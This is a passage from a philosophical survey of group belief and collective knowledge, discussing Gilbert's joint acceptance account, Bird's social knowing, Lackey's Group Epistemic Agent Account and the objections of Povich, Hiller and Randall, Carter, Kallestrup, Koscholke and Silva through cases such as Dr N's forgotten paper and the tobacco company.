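Only the last of these can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Under the first two, one member agrees with the group about everything. Under the large-majority rule, fewer than one member in k dissents from any accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them and whatever follows from them.

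Logic does not determine which propositions should serve as premises. Someone who is surest that the defendant is not liable could reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises must be false. The same judges with the same opinions can therefore give either verdict, depending on how the court organises the vote. Similarly, Ball argues in *Critical Notice* that two companies could have the same members with the same beliefs, but hold different beliefs as companies because someone who runs one has a junior job in the other.

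### Is it belief or only acceptance?

Critics whom Gilbert calls *rejectionists* agree that people make joint commitments of this kind, but they say the result is acceptance rather than belief. They take this distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. On his view, to believe p is to be disposed to feel that p is true, while to accept p is to have a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not one feels that it is true. A defence lawyer may believe that her client is guilty but refuse to accept this in her closing argument.

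Most rejectionists put less weight on feelings than on other differences between belief and acceptance. In their view, belief is involuntary, aims at truth and responds to evidence, whereas acceptance is voluntary, aims at usefulness and can vary with context. By these tests, a view that people adopt to end a meeting looks like acceptance. If knowledge requires belief, a group could then never know something merely because it was true and its members had jointly committed to it.

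Gilbert answered the rejectionists in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), and she and Pilchman develop two of her replies. The first is that only the person or group that accepts something can will the acceptance. For example, one of six strangers in a train compartment says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur their agreement. They now collectively believe that it is stuffy. But they were not a group until they agreed, so there was no group to will the belief.

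An existing group can also form a view without willing it. When a philosophy professor says at the end of a very long meeting that it has gone on long enough and everyone assents, the department has not decided to believe this. By contrast, professors worried about morale might agree that they *needed* to believe that their department was one of the best in the world. Gilbert thinks they would still have to take a further step and agree that it *was* one of the best. The philosopher Raul Hakli objects that a group can take that step whenever it likes. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that such views might turn out to be neither belief nor acceptance.

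Their second reply is that philosophers developed both concepts by thinking about individuals, so there is no reason to expect either to fit groups. They propose studying what groups do in its own right and calling it collective belief. Wray defended the rejectionists in *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?* (2003). Townsend, in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015), agrees that Gilbert's wording invites the objection and revises the wording to say that the members are jointly committed "to p as true".

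The train example shows that a group can have a view without deciding to, but it does not show that the view responds to evidence, which matters more for knowledge. Rolin avoids the dispute over labels by counting justified true acceptance as knowledge. The second reply is a bigger problem for the claim that groups know things, because if collective belief differs in kind from individual belief, we cannot assume that truth and good grounds turn it into knowledge just because they do so for a person's belief.

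### Companies that lie and ignore evidence

Lackey's best-known objection concerns lying. In *Group belief*, on Oxford University Press's blog, she describes a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris, whose directors all believe that smoking is highly addictive and causes lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company publishes this in its advertisements. This looks like lying, but the joint acceptance account implies that it isn't, because a liar says something she believes to be false and, on that account, the company believes what it says.

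Gilbert's defenders could answer that the directors have committed themselves only to *saying* that smoking is safe. If they privately set money aside for lawsuits, for instance, the company would not be acting like one person who believes smoking is safe. This reply is harder to make against Lackey's version, in which the directors act and plan in line with the official position as well as supporting it in public. But the more thoroughly a company plans on the assumption that smoking is safe, the less its statements resemble an ordinary lie.

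The worry behind this objection is that joint acceptance makes belief too easy to control. The directors could reverse the company's belief in an afternoon, without new evidence. Ball notes that Lackey is officially neutral on whether this alone refutes the account, though he thinks it motivates her other objections. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups'*, finds Lackey's case against joint acceptance conclusive, though Simion also defends a non-summative account, a different one.

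Hyska explains in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (2023) that the tobacco case is also a problem for accounts based on voting, since directors could plan their votes to give the company a convenient belief. The problem arises only if insincere votes count. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes an account on which a group believes a conclusion when most operative members believe each of its premises, however they vote. The three judges are sincere, so nobody could accuse their court of lying.

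Lackey raises a further objection in The Philosophers' Magazine that bears more directly on knowledge. Suppose everyone at the tobacco company knows the research on lung cancer and thinks it is a good reason to print warning labels, but they refuse to adopt it as the *company's* reason. If a group has only the reasons its members jointly accept, the company has no reason to print the labels. It might even have good grounds for believing smoking is safe, if the only evidence it has accepted is a few careful studies of small samples in which no smoker fell ill. Lackey thinks this is absurd and concludes that a group's evidence cannot depend entirely on what its members choose to accept.

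Kallestrup's jury also sets aside evidence its members have, but it does not choose which evidence to exclude. The rule against hearsay is set before the trial and applies whichever side the hearsay favours, whereas the tobacco company ignores the research because of its findings. This makes the jury's claim to knowledge stronger than the company's, though it does not answer Lackey's complaint that the rule exists for fairness.

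### From a position to knowledge

Rolin defines collective knowledge as justified true belief or acceptance that a group holds as a body. A joint commitment is enough for the group to hold a view, but it does not make the view true or justified. The group must also have good grounds for the view and hold it because of them.

Joe and Karen fail this test even if the day is lovely, because they were only being polite and would probably have said the same if it had been drizzling. Lackey gives the more serious example of a philosophy department whose members jointly agree that Jane Smith is the best-qualified applicant. None of them believes it, but they choose her because they expect the administration to approve her. If she is the best, the department is right by luck.

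A vote can do better, because sincere votes are evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the group. Suppose that each judge is right 80% of the time on each question, that their errors are independent, and that each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote. If each of the three judges rejects a different premise, every premise passes by two votes to one. The no vote cancels one yes vote, which leaves each premise 80% likely to be true. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The court's verdict is therefore little better than a coin toss, and nobody would call it knowledge even if it were correct.

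With 99 voters the result is very different. If a different third of them rejects each premise, each premise wins by 66 votes to 33, and still no voter accepts the conclusion. Even if each voter is right only 60% of the time, the odds in favour of each premise are more than 600,000 to one, so the group has excellent grounds for a conclusion that every member rejects.

This assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they have all read the same misleading report. The group can know something that no member believes only until the members take in the result of their vote, because the totals give each of them strong reason to accept the premise he rejected, and anyone who does so will accept the conclusion.

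*In What Sense Is Scientific Knowledge Collective Knowledge?* argues that philosophers have confused *jointly committed knowledge* with *irreducibly collective knowledge*, which set different conditions for saying that a group knows something. For example, members of a research team might jointly commit to a result that each of them has checked and knows. Their knowledge would be jointly committed but not irreducibly collective, because we need not credit the group with anything beyond what its members know.

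The UN Population Commission is the opposite case. If it knows that the birth rate is rising, its knowledge does not reduce to what its members know, since none of them is aware of the finding. They have not agreed on it either. At most, they could have committed in advance to whatever the computer reports, as followers commit to whatever their leader will say. That would make the finding the commission's official position, but the grounds for the finding would still be the data and the calculation.

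## Bird's account of knowledge held in institutions and records

According to Alexander Bird's account of *social knowing*, a group can know something that its members have never agreed on, such as the UN commission's finding. The account focuses on how a group's institutions produce, check and use information. Bird proposed it for science in 2010. In *Knowing science* (Bird, 2022), he still holds that science progresses by adding to a stock of knowledge that belongs to the scientific community.

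### Dr Q and Dr N

Bird's argument starts from two imaginary scientists. Dr Q is a recluse who makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies with the results hidden among her papers. Dr N works in a field of mainstream science that few people follow. The *Journal of X-ology* reviews and publishes his discovery, and a handful of people read it. A few years later, Dr N is dead, and the editor, referees and readers have all died or forgotten the paper. A few years after that, Professor O needs a result from his field and finds the paper through an index. She cites it in her own widely read work, and many other scientists then read Dr N's paper.

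Bird thinks the scientific community never knew Dr Q's result, although she did, so an individual's knowledge is not sufficient for the community's. He thinks the community knew Dr N's result all along, even when nobody alive was aware of it, because any scientist who needed it could have found it through the normal channels. If so, individual knowledge is not necessary either. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, points out that on Bird's account the community would have known the result even if Professor O had never looked for it, as long as she could have found it.

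A defender of the summative account can agree with Bird about Dr Q, since on that account one recluse's knowledge is not enough for the group to know. Dr N's case is the controversial one. Comparing the two also gives Bird an argument that group knowledge does not supervene on members' minds, like the one about the two clubs and their ledgers. Once both scientists are dead and forgotten, the only relevant difference between their results is that Dr N's is in a journal.

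### The conditions for social knowing

Bird does not start from a definition of individual knowledge, and he doubts that there is a correct one. He asks what knowledge does for a person and looks for structures that do the same for a group. His three conditions for a social knower are:

1. *Propositional outputs.* The group characteristically produces statements that can be true or false. Science produces journal articles, whereas a brewery produces beer.
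2. *Truth-filtering.* It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true, such as peer review. Office gossip produces plenty of statements but has no such mechanism.
3. *Function of outputs.* The statements feed into the group's actions or into further inquiry, as when a published finding changes health policy or prompts a new experiment.

Bird also says that accessibility makes knowledge social. For science, this means that other scientists can get the information when they need it, even if the public cannot.

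The "if and only if" version of this account is Lackey's reconstruction. Bird did not present his conditions as necessary and sufficient, but Povich accepts the reconstruction both as a reading of Bird and as the right account. On this version, a social structure knows that p exactly when p is true, the structure meets the three conditions, and the members who need the information can get it. Taken literally, this does not require p itself to have come out of the structure's filter, because the three conditions describe the structure as a whole. A fact that nobody ever checked or even stated could therefore count as known if members were able to work it out.

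The conditions also assume that there is a group capable of knowing. Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, asks when a collection of people is more than the sum of its members and when such a group knows something. He answers with ideas from research on distributed cognition, which studies how people and instruments share a mental task, and from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. He also asks whether the growth of scientific knowledge is growth in what some social entity knows, and he answers that it is.

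Durkheim distinguished *mechanical* solidarity, which binds people who share views and values, from *organic* solidarity, which binds people who do different jobs and therefore need one another, like the organs of a body. Bird thinks that the division of labour gives scientists organic solidarity. A climate scientist, for example, depends on satellite engineers and statisticians whose work she could not do herself. On this view, that dependence makes the scientific community a single knower, and its members need not make a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes.

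Kallestrup uses the same distinction against Bird. He thinks that only research teams have organic solidarity, and that scientists in general merely share views, values and attitudes. But he grants that the division of labour makes scientists depend on one another, which is what Durkheim meant by organic. His real objection is that dependence isn't enough without a shared goal. Hiller and Randall require much less of a group. They imagine three people who walk their dogs in the same park every Tuesday. The three become a group when they exchange phone numbers so they can check on anyone who doesn't turn up, and the group then knows some things, such as the numbers stored in their phones.

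### Can a group act on what none of its members knows?

Lackey, who requires at least some members to believe a proposition on good grounds, has several objections to Bird. One of them combines two principles:

- *The knowledge–action principle.* Someone knows that p only if it is epistemically rational for them to act as if p, meaning that their grounds are good enough for them to treat p as a reason.
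- *The group–member action principle.* A group does something only if at least one member does something that contributes to it.

Let d be Dr N's forgotten result, and suppose that a certain drug works only if d is true. Lackey's argument then goes as follows:

1. If the scientific community knows d, it is epistemically rational for it to act as if d, for instance by approving the drug.
2. The community can approve the drug only through its members.
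3. No member is aware of d, so members who approved the drug would be right only by luck.
4. It is therefore not rational for the community to act as if d.
5. So the community does not know d.

Povich replies that "act as if" is ambiguous. A woman who knows that the milk in her fridge is off acts *on* what she knows if she drinks her coffee black for that reason. If she drinks it black out of habit, she acts only *in accordance with* what she knows. Knowing a fact makes it rational to act on it, but doesn't make an action rational if it fits the fact only by coincidence. Regulators who approve the drug without any input from Dr N's paper act merely in accordance with d. Povich agrees that this would be irrational, but an individual can make the same mistake about something she knows, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know it.

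Povich still has to explain how a community could act on d when nobody is aware of it. He imagines two linked computer systems that scientists trust with good reason. The first scans old papers for statistical significance, statistical power, effect size and other signs of quality. It sends any result that meets the community's standards to the second, which recommends decisions. The first system selects Dr N's result, the second recommends developing a drug based on it, and an official who has never heard of d clicks "approve". A member has contributed to the decision, as the group–member principle requires, and Dr N's paper has helped cause the decision in an appropriate way.

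This reply succeeds against the argument as Lackey states it, because the members' ignorance no longer implies that the community would be right only by luck. It helps less with the Dr N case, because Bird's original story has no such systems, so the paper can affect a decision only if somebody finds and reads it. That person then knows the result, and the case no longer shows a community acting on something that none of its members knows.

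In Lackey's example of the UN commission, a computer sends the commission's finding about the Latino birth rate directly to the newspaper. Lackey doubts that the commission has done anything here, any more than a lift acts when its doors open automatically. Povich partly agrees. He thinks that for a group to act, a member's act must be part of the group's act. The members entered the data, but none of them takes part in sending the announcement.

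Lackey also considers a vote by the commission on whether to increase funding for programmes for Latinos. She thinks the members would vote no, because they have no evidence that this population is growing. The computer's finding would have no connection with what the commission does.

Hiller and Randall accept this description but think the knowledge–action principle needs a qualification. A person who knows the answer to a question may still get it wrong if caught off guard, so knowledge makes action rational only in suitable circumstances. Polling members who have not seen the finding isn't a suitable way for the commission to use it. Suppose instead that the commission decides in advance to vote for more funding if the computer finds a rising birth rate, and against it if the computer finds a falling one. It finds a rising rate, and an intern whose only job is to press the voting buttons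 presses "yes" without having seen the data. The commission has then acted on the finding, and for a good reason, although nobody in it knows that the birth rate is rising.

The example refutes the claim that a group cannot act rationally on a fact that none of its members know. It is weaker evidence that the commission *knows* the fact. Lackey could answer that the members acted on their knowledge that the computer was reliable and that the vote should follow its result. Hiller and Randall agree that members will know conditionals of this sort, but think the most natural explanation of the vote is that the commission learned that the birth rate was rising.

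Hiller and Randall's qualification also creates a problem, because if one prearranged vote is enough, almost any reliable device connected to a decision will give its owners knowledge. A person who knows that the birth rate is rising can use the fact in ways that nobody planned, such as correcting a friend or doubting a newspaper report. Hiller and Randall accept that groups are less flexible, because people set them up for narrow purposes. But Bird's case for social knowing relies on an analogy with individual knowledge, and this difference weakens the analogy.

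### Knowing and being able to find out

Lackey thinks that Dr N's colleagues were in a position to know his result but did not know it. She compares the scientific community to a person with an unopened letter on her desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person can find out about the crime by opening the letter, but she does not know about it yet. In the same way, the community could have found out that d by looking up Dr N's paper.

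Povich objects that comparing the paper to an unopened letter assumes what Lackey needs to prove. A person who hasn't opened a letter does not know what is in it, but whether the community already knows what is in Dr N's paper is the point in dispute. He suggests comparing the paper to a memory that someone has but is not recalling. The community would then already know d, even though individual scientists would only be in a position to know it.

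Neither comparison fits very well. Dr N's paper differs from an unopened letter because referees and an editor have already read it and judged it on the community's behalf. It differs from a memory because Professor O can't just recall the result. She has to find the paper, read it and decide whether to trust it, much as she would with a letter. Povich has shown that Lackey's analogy is inconclusive, but his own is too.

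Koons (2021), in *Knowledge as a collective status*, supports Bird's view by asking what people achieve when they say that something is known. He thinks such statements help people coordinate by maintaining agreement on true beliefs and on reliable ways of finding things out. He concludes that every claim to knowledge really has the form "We know that p", even when only a few experts have the belief. This account works well for results that experts know and others rely on, but it is harder to apply to Dr N's paper, because a result that everyone has forgotten cannot help anyone coordinate until somebody finds it again.

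Lackey has a case in which accessible information plainly falls short of knowledge. It involves three officers of the Chicago police:

- Officer A knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, has been missing from the Rogers Park neighbourhood since the morning.
- Officer B lives next door to the Smiths and saw Jimmy leave the house in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, but does not know that he is missing.
- Officer C, on patrol in the next neighbourhood, saw a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking through a park with a man.

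Together, the officers could work out that the boy in the park is probably Jimmy. This is close to distributed knowledge, except that the three facts make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. If accessibility were enough for knowledge, the police would know that Jimmy was probably in the park, since any of the officers could have found out by asking the other two. Yet no officer had a reason to stop the man, and it seems wrong to say that the police knew, though perhaps they should have. Lackey argues that Bird's account cannot distinguish what a group knows from what it should have known.

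Hiller and Randall agree that the police did not know, and they give up the claim that accessibility is sufficient for knowledge. They appeal instead to a group's *epistemic structure*, the arrangement of people and devices it uses to gather, combine and store information for its purposes. A group knows that p only if its structure is designed to obtain information of that general kind and is working properly. Part of the Chicago police's job is to find missing children quickly, but they had no system for combining the three reports. This explains why they did not know and why an auditor could blame them for not knowing.

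Now suppose that officers must send their reports to a central computer, which switches on a light and prints a page when the reports together indicate where a missing child probably is. The mayor asks about Jimmy just as the page comes out, and a clerk hands it to him without looking at it. According to Hiller and Randall, the police knew where Jimmy probably was and passed this knowledge on to the mayor, although no officer was aware of it. If the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, the police would not have known. The officers' minds would be the same in both cases, so Hiller and Randall conclude that what the police know does not supervene on the officers' minds.

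Hiller and Randall also argue that accessibility isn't necessary for collective knowledge, using an imaginary club called the Pi Society. Each of its 1,000 members memorises a different run of 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists the members in the right order. Hiller and Randall think that the society knows the first million digits, even though no member could ever hold them all in mind. They also think that if a fire destroyed the sheet, the society would lose this knowledge at once, even if nobody noticed. This last claim holds only if the members don't know their own places in the order, because otherwise they could write the list out again.

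If accessibility is neither sufficient nor necessary for collective knowledge, something else must explain why Dr N's paper counts as part of what science knows while a clue buried in a police archive is not part of what the police know. Hiller and Randall answer that scientists expect to search old publications and maintain journals and indexes so that they can, whereas police officers look in the archive only occasionally. On their view, two groups could have equally good access to a piece of information, but only one of them would know it.

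This agrees with what Bird wrote near the end of his 2010 paper, that it is essential for information to play a role in a group's decisions and that accessibility is only the main way it comes to do so. Lackey mentions this in a footnote but keeps accessibility in her reconstruction. Her police example therefore refutes her reconstruction and Bird's earlier statement about accessibility, but not the view he gives at the end of the paper.

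Hiller and Randall defend only part of what Bird says about science. They think that some theories may count as scientific knowledge only if there is a consensus among researchers now working on them, and that authors sometimes accept what they publish without believing it. Their account explains well why the police lack knowledge in the first version of the police case, where nothing combines the reports, but it is less convincing about the second. A printed page that nobody has read still looks a lot like Lackey's unopened letter, and Hiller and Randall give no reason to abandon the view that knowing requires a mind to take in the information.

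### When scientists come to believe the opposite

Lackey's last objection adds to the story of Dr N. While his paper is forgotten, many scientists come to believe that d is false. They agree on this at conferences, assert it in lectures, and approve cancer drugs that would work only if d were false. Their belief looks like an ordinary rebutting defeater. Carter sets out the dilemma that Lackey poses for Bird.

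If the new belief did destroy the community's knowledge of d, scientific knowledge would be fragile, because almost every subject has dissenting scientists. It would also be odd if living scientists' beliefs could take away the community's knowledge of d when none of their beliefs helped to support it.

If the community instead still knows d, it knows d while believing the opposite, which would exempt groups from the ordinary standards of rationality. Bird could avoid this by saying that the community knows d without believing it, but Lackey thinks this would remove the difference between knowing something and merely being in a position to know it.

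Hiller and Randall accept the first option. They think science knows less than people suppose, and that minds do contribute something positive, since Dr N had to do the work and write the paper. This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well. A person's knowledge can likewise rest on work she did years ago and be destroyed by what she believes today.

Povich prefers the second option. He draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable method available that would have led her to a different belief. The scientists could have searched the literature, which Povich calls "social introspection" because the community would be consulting something it already has. He concludes that the belief that d is false loses its justification and the knowledge of d survives. If misleading publications also supported the opposite view,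 he allows that the two sides might cancel each other out, and the community would then know neither.

That is persuasive about the scientists' new belief, which they formed carelessly, but it does not follow that the community still knows d. Suppose a man once wrote a friend's phone number correctly in his diary and now confidently remembers a different number. Because of the diary, he should be less sure, but few people would say that he still knows the right number.

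Povich's other suggestion is to give up defeaters and rely instead on a rule that one must not believe what one does not know. The community breaks this rule by believing that d is false, which would explain what it does wrong without implying that it loses knowledge. But this solves the problem by rejecting a standard part of the theory of individual knowledge, so it will not appeal to anyone who thinks that defeaters are real.

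### Defeaters and the moderate claim

Carter agrees with Lackey that defeaters are a problem for Bird's radical view, but he argues that they are also a problem for the moderate claim that a group can know something no member knows. In his example, a committee of three experts follows the strictest scientific standards and jointly concludes that a Japanese pot was made in about 14,000 BC. All three experts are also young-earth creationists who privately believe that the world is less than 6,000 years old. On the joint acceptance account, the committee can know the pot's age even though no member believes it.

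Suppose that a second test now suggests that the pot is much younger. The committee ought to be able to lose its knowledge in the normal way, by acquiring a defeater. Carter argues that it cannot:

1. The committee believes that the pot dates from 14,000 BC only if its members have committed themselves to acting as if it does.
2. The committee can come to believe the second test only if at least one member does something to bring this about.
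3. Any member who does so is not acting as if the pot dates from 14,000 BC, and therefore breaks the commitment.
4. So if the committee comes to believe the second test, it no longer holds its original belief.
5. A new belief can defeat an old one only if the committee holds both.
6. So the new belief can never be a defeater for the old one.

Replacing "believes" with "accepts" throughout doesn't help, because the same argument still works. Carter makes a similar argument about normative defeaters, the beliefs that a group ought to have. What the evidence requires of people does not depend on their goals or agreements. On the joint acceptance account, however, each member's commitment is conditional on the others' commitments. A member who ought to get the group to adopt the new belief would therefore have a duty that both is and is not conditional.

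The third step of the main argument is the easiest to question. Gilbert allows members to voice personal doubts about a collective belief, and an expert can give her colleagues a new test result without denying their conclusion. Carter's own solution also removes this step. He suggests that members commit to acting on a view only when their evidence is strong enough for the stakes, and that they also commit to reporting anything that changes the evidence or the stakes.

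In his example, a committee has ranked three students for scholarships of £100,000, £50,000 and £25,000 and rated its evidence seven out of ten. A member called Rebus discovers that one student's test score was a perfect 36, not 27. He also learns that this student has previously won a discrimination lawsuit, which makes a wrong decision riskier. He enters this in the committee's database, as members have committed themselves to do. The committee still holds its ranking, but no longer has good enough grounds to rely on it.

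### Group knowledge without the library

Kallestrup avoids Carter's argument in a different way, by not tying group belief to joint acceptance. His position lies between the summative account and Bird's. He accepts that some group knowledge does not reduce to what members know, but unlike Bird he thinks that the members and how they work together determine everything the group knows.

Kallestrup uses another of Bird's cases to support this. Dr X, a physicist, is trying to show that p, and Dr Y, a mathematician, is trying to prove that if p, then q. They write the final step in advance and arrange for an assistant to publish a paper concluding that q if both of them succeed. Both send in their results and the assistant publishes the paper, but neither has heard whether the other succeeded. Kallestrup thinks the team knows q although neither scientist does. He also has an answer to Lackey's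 objection about action, since each scientist acted on something he knew when he sent in his part, and the two had planned how the parts would fit together.

Dr N's community fails Kallestrup's test. If the library burned down and the journal's website disappeared, the community would lose its supposed knowledge of d without any change in its members. The research team would still know q, because its knowledge depends on what X, Y and the assistant know and have done. Kallestrup concludes that the team has a standing belief in q, which its members could easily retrieve, while the scientific community is only ready to form a belief in d.

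The two cases probably do not differ this much. Neither X nor Y can retrieve q from memory, because neither knows that the other has succeeded. They would first have to write to each other and then draw the conclusion. That looks more like being ready to form a belief than having one. If so, by Kallestrup's own standard, the team lacks the belief that knowledge requires.

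## Lackey's requirement that some members believe on good grounds

Unlike Bird and Kallestrup, Jennifer Lackey does not allow a group to know something that none of its members believes. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she argues that a group's belief is justified only if some of its operative members, the people with a say in the group, hold it themselves on good grounds. Her Group Epistemic Agent Account is a theory of justified belief, but if knowledge requires justified belief, it also limits what a group can know.

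On this account, a group has a justified belief that p exactly when three conditions hold:

- *1a.* A significant percentage of its operative members have a justified belief that p.
- *1b.* Their grounds for believing p, added together, form a coherent set.
- *2.* Suppose the members disclosed all their evidence about p and discussed it rationally, as their duties as individuals and as a group require. Nothing would then come to light that, added to their grounds, left p too improbable to believe.

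Lackey allows a "significant percentage" to be anything from a single dictatorial member to every member, in a passage that Koscholke (2020) quotes in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*.

Condition 1a rules out several cases that other philosophers found persuasive. No member of the UN commission believes its finding about the birth rate, and none of Carter's three creationists believes that the pot is 16,000 years old. On Lackey's account, neither group has a justified belief, so neither has knowledge.

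Lackey's main reason for this requirement is the case of a tobacco company whose directors refuse to accept the research on lung cancer. Individuals cannot choose their evidence by refusing to accept it, so she ties a group's justification to that of its members.

### When the members' grounds conflict

Lackey explains condition 1b in The Philosophers' Magazine with an example about 99 prison guards. They all know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good evidence that Alan alone is planning one, a third that Bart alone is, and a third that Chris alone is. All 99 infer that somebody is planning an escape.

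If a group is justified in believing whatever most of its members are justified in believing, these guards are justified as a group in believing that somebody is planning an escape. But 66 of them have a justified belief that it isn't Alan, 66 that it isn't Bart and 66 that it isn't Chris, so the group is also justified in believing that nobody is planning one. Lackey calls this the Group Justification Paradox. Condition 1b removes the paradox because, under it, the group is not justified in believing that somebody is planning an escape, even though every guard is.

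This requirement may be too strict, because evidence can conflict about who is planning an escape and still show that somebody is. Suppose there is initially a 70% chance that nobody is planning one and a 10% chance for each of the three inmates. The evidence against each man is independent, and is 100 times as likely if he is the plotter as if another inmate is or nobody is. The evidence against Alan alone makes it 94% likely that there is a plot. All three bodies of evidence together make it 98% likely, although they leave the three men equally likely to be the plotter.

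The result is different if the evidence against each man also clears the other two. If the evidence against each man is 100 times *less* likely when one of the others is the plotter than when nobody is, the combined evidence makes a plot less than 1% likely. Lackey's verdict is right for guards with this kind of evidence. Condition 2 would give that verdict without 1b, because it already depends on what the combined evidence supports.

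Lackey also requires coherent grounds for a group to have a belief, justified or not. She argues that if members believe something for conflicting reasons, some may take new evidence to support the belief while others take it to count against it, and the members will disagree about what to do next. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, replies with the example of an anti-vaccination group that believes a certain vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half the members think the disease is serious but the vaccine is salt water, and the other half think the vaccine may work but the disease is mild. The shared belief still explains what the group does, and a member who denied it might be thrown out. Nagel suggests calling the belief irrational rather than denying that the group has it.

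Coherent grounds can cause the same trouble, as Dunn argues in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review that shares the book's title. Some security advisers might think a country is stable because its economy is sound, and others because its politics are. These grounds fit together, but if the economy collapses, it is just as unclear whether the group's belief has lost its support. Both objections target Lackey's theory of group belief, so she can still say that a belief with incoherent grounds is unjustified.

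### Evidence that members keep to themselves

Condition 2 is the most distinctive part of the account. We can see how it works in a simplified version of one of Lackey's cases, in which three museum guards all believe that a man stole a painting last night:

- Grace heard a man's voice in the gallery just before the alarm went off.
- Hugh saw someone in a man's coat on the security camera.
- Iris found a man's name at the end of the day's visitors' book.

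But Hugh knows that the voice came from a recorded audio guide. Iris knows that all the cleaners, men and women, wear that kind of coat. Grace knows that the last visitor in the book left an hour before the theft. None of them has told the others.

Each guard justifiably believes that the thief was a man, because none has any reason to doubt their own ground for believing it. The three grounds are also coherent, so the guards meet conditions 1a and 1b. But for each ground, one of the other guards has an undercutting defeater. If all three disclosed what they knew, they would have no reason left to think that the thief was a man rather than a woman. The group therefore fails condition 2, so its belief is unjustified even though every member's is justified.

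The members need not share their evidence. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, describes three detectives who each have different evidence that the same man stole a painting. They are too busy to go through it together, so they tell one another only that they have strong evidence of a theft. Silva thinks the team is justified in believing that there was a theft. The belief is also justified on Lackey's account, because full disclosure would reveal nothing against it.

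The condition also covers evidence that members ought to have gathered. In another of Silva's examples, based on one of Lackey's, the detectives stop investigating after ten minutes with good evidence of a theft. In five more minutes, they would have learned that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. They know that they could easily find out more and that it might matter. Their evidence supports their belief, but the team is not justified, because it should have kept looking.

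Some of these duties exist only because people belong to a group. Hugh has a duty to tell others about the audio guide because he is a guard investigating a theft with his colleagues, whereas an ordinary visitor would have no particular duty to do so. Lackey therefore thinks that a group can fail to meet a standard that does not apply to its members as private individuals.

Lackey describes her position as neither strictly summative nor non-summative because it makes justified members necessary but not sufficient. The first requirement brings her close to summativism, but the members' grounds and the group's duties matter too. Ball objects that there cannot be a middle way between a view and its negation. If summativism is the view that a group believes something if and only if enough of its members do, then Lackey rejects it. He adds that operative members are defined by their positions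 in the group, so her account depends on the group's structure as well as on what individuals think.

Lackey, however, is on the summative side of the most important question, because she denies that a group can know something that none of its members believes. Her account also implies that Kallestrup's jury does not know that the driver is guilty, because none of the jurors has a justified belief that he is.

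### Must any member believe it?

Koscholke offers a counterexample to condition 1a. The founder of a lemonade company, Mrs Smith, protects its secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as the company has employees. If there are four employees and the password is KIWI, she tells them the following:

- Employee 1: the first letter is K.
- Employee 2: if the first letter is K, the second is I.
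- Employee 3: if the second letter is I, the third is W.
- Employee 4: if the third letter is W, the fourth is I.

No employee believes the last letter is I, but what they know between them implies that it is. Koscholke thinks the group knows the password and therefore has a justified belief about its last letter. Mrs Smith does not give each employee one letter, because the fourth employee would then know the last letter, and Lackey could count one employee as a significant percentage of the members.

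He gives three arguments that the group knows the password. If the employees were in a closed room, someone passing in written questions would get much the same answers as from one person who knew the password. The group can also appropriately act on the password when it decides to reveal the recipe. And Mrs Smith could naturally say that she wanted the whole group, but no smaller number of employees, to know the password.

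Lackey would probably say that the employees are only in a position to know it, like the person with an unopened letter on her desk. Koscholke replies that people know things they have never brought to mind. Someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that it is either Thursday or snowing in Peru, even if she has never considered this. He also borrows Bird's example that the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1945, although the information was secret and inaccessible to most of them.

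Neither reply helps much. A person who has never considered whether it is Thursday or snowing in Peru may be ready to form the belief without yet holding it, like someone who has not yet multiplied 17 by 23. The bomb was a secret, but the people who built it knew the secret, so it is not an example of information that nobody had taken in.

The argument about the closed room has a similar problem. For the group to give the last letter, the first employee must tell the second that the first letter is K, the second must work out the next letter and pass it on, and so on. The group can answer only after the fourth employee has worked out that the last letter is I, and by then a member believes it. Koscholke answers a related worry about delay by pointing out that with a very long password, a large group might be as quick as one person. But however quick the group is, a member still believes the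 answer before the group can give it. The password example is a case of distributed knowledge, and it gives little reason to think that distributed knowledge is the ordinary kind. Koscholke does not regard his arguments as conclusive.

Silva challenges condition 1a without relying on scattered information. He points out that a group may respond well to its members' evidence even when the members respond badly to it. For example, every member of a medical panel might have good trial data on a drug but base their own belief that it works on its lucky name. If the panel bases its conclusion on the data, its belief seems justified even though no member's is. Lackey could reply that members who follow the data well enough to agree on a conclusion will usually come to believe it because of the data too. That seems likely but isn't guaranteed.

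On Silva's rival account, a group is justified in believing p on the basis of some evidence when the evidence is a good enough reason to believe p, enough of the operative members have no further evidence that defeats it, and the group is responsible in believing p on that basis. Unlike Lackey, Silva does not require any member to justifiably believe p.

This is a serious challenge, because most of Lackey's own examples do not support that requirement. The prison guards, the museum guards and the hasty detectives show that a group must take account of its members' evidence and look for more when it should. Silva agrees, and can also explain the example of the tobacco company, whose directors have the cancer research whether or not they accept it. Schwengerer revises the joint acceptance account in a similar way. On the revised account, members' agreement creates the group's justification,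 but the evidence people can expect the group to consider depends on its members. Support for condition 1a therefore has to come mainly from Lackey's objections to Bird, such as the unopened letter.

### Whose beliefs count?

Simion questions whether operative members matter so much. In her imaginary country, Darmania, almost everyone believes without evidence that witches exist. Only the king and his three-member government know that they don't. If the government are the operative members, Lackey's account implies that the Darmanians have a justified belief that there are no witches, which sounds wrong. In a second version, almost everyone knows that witches don't exist, but the king and his government believe in them. It then seems right to say that the Darmanians know there are no witches.

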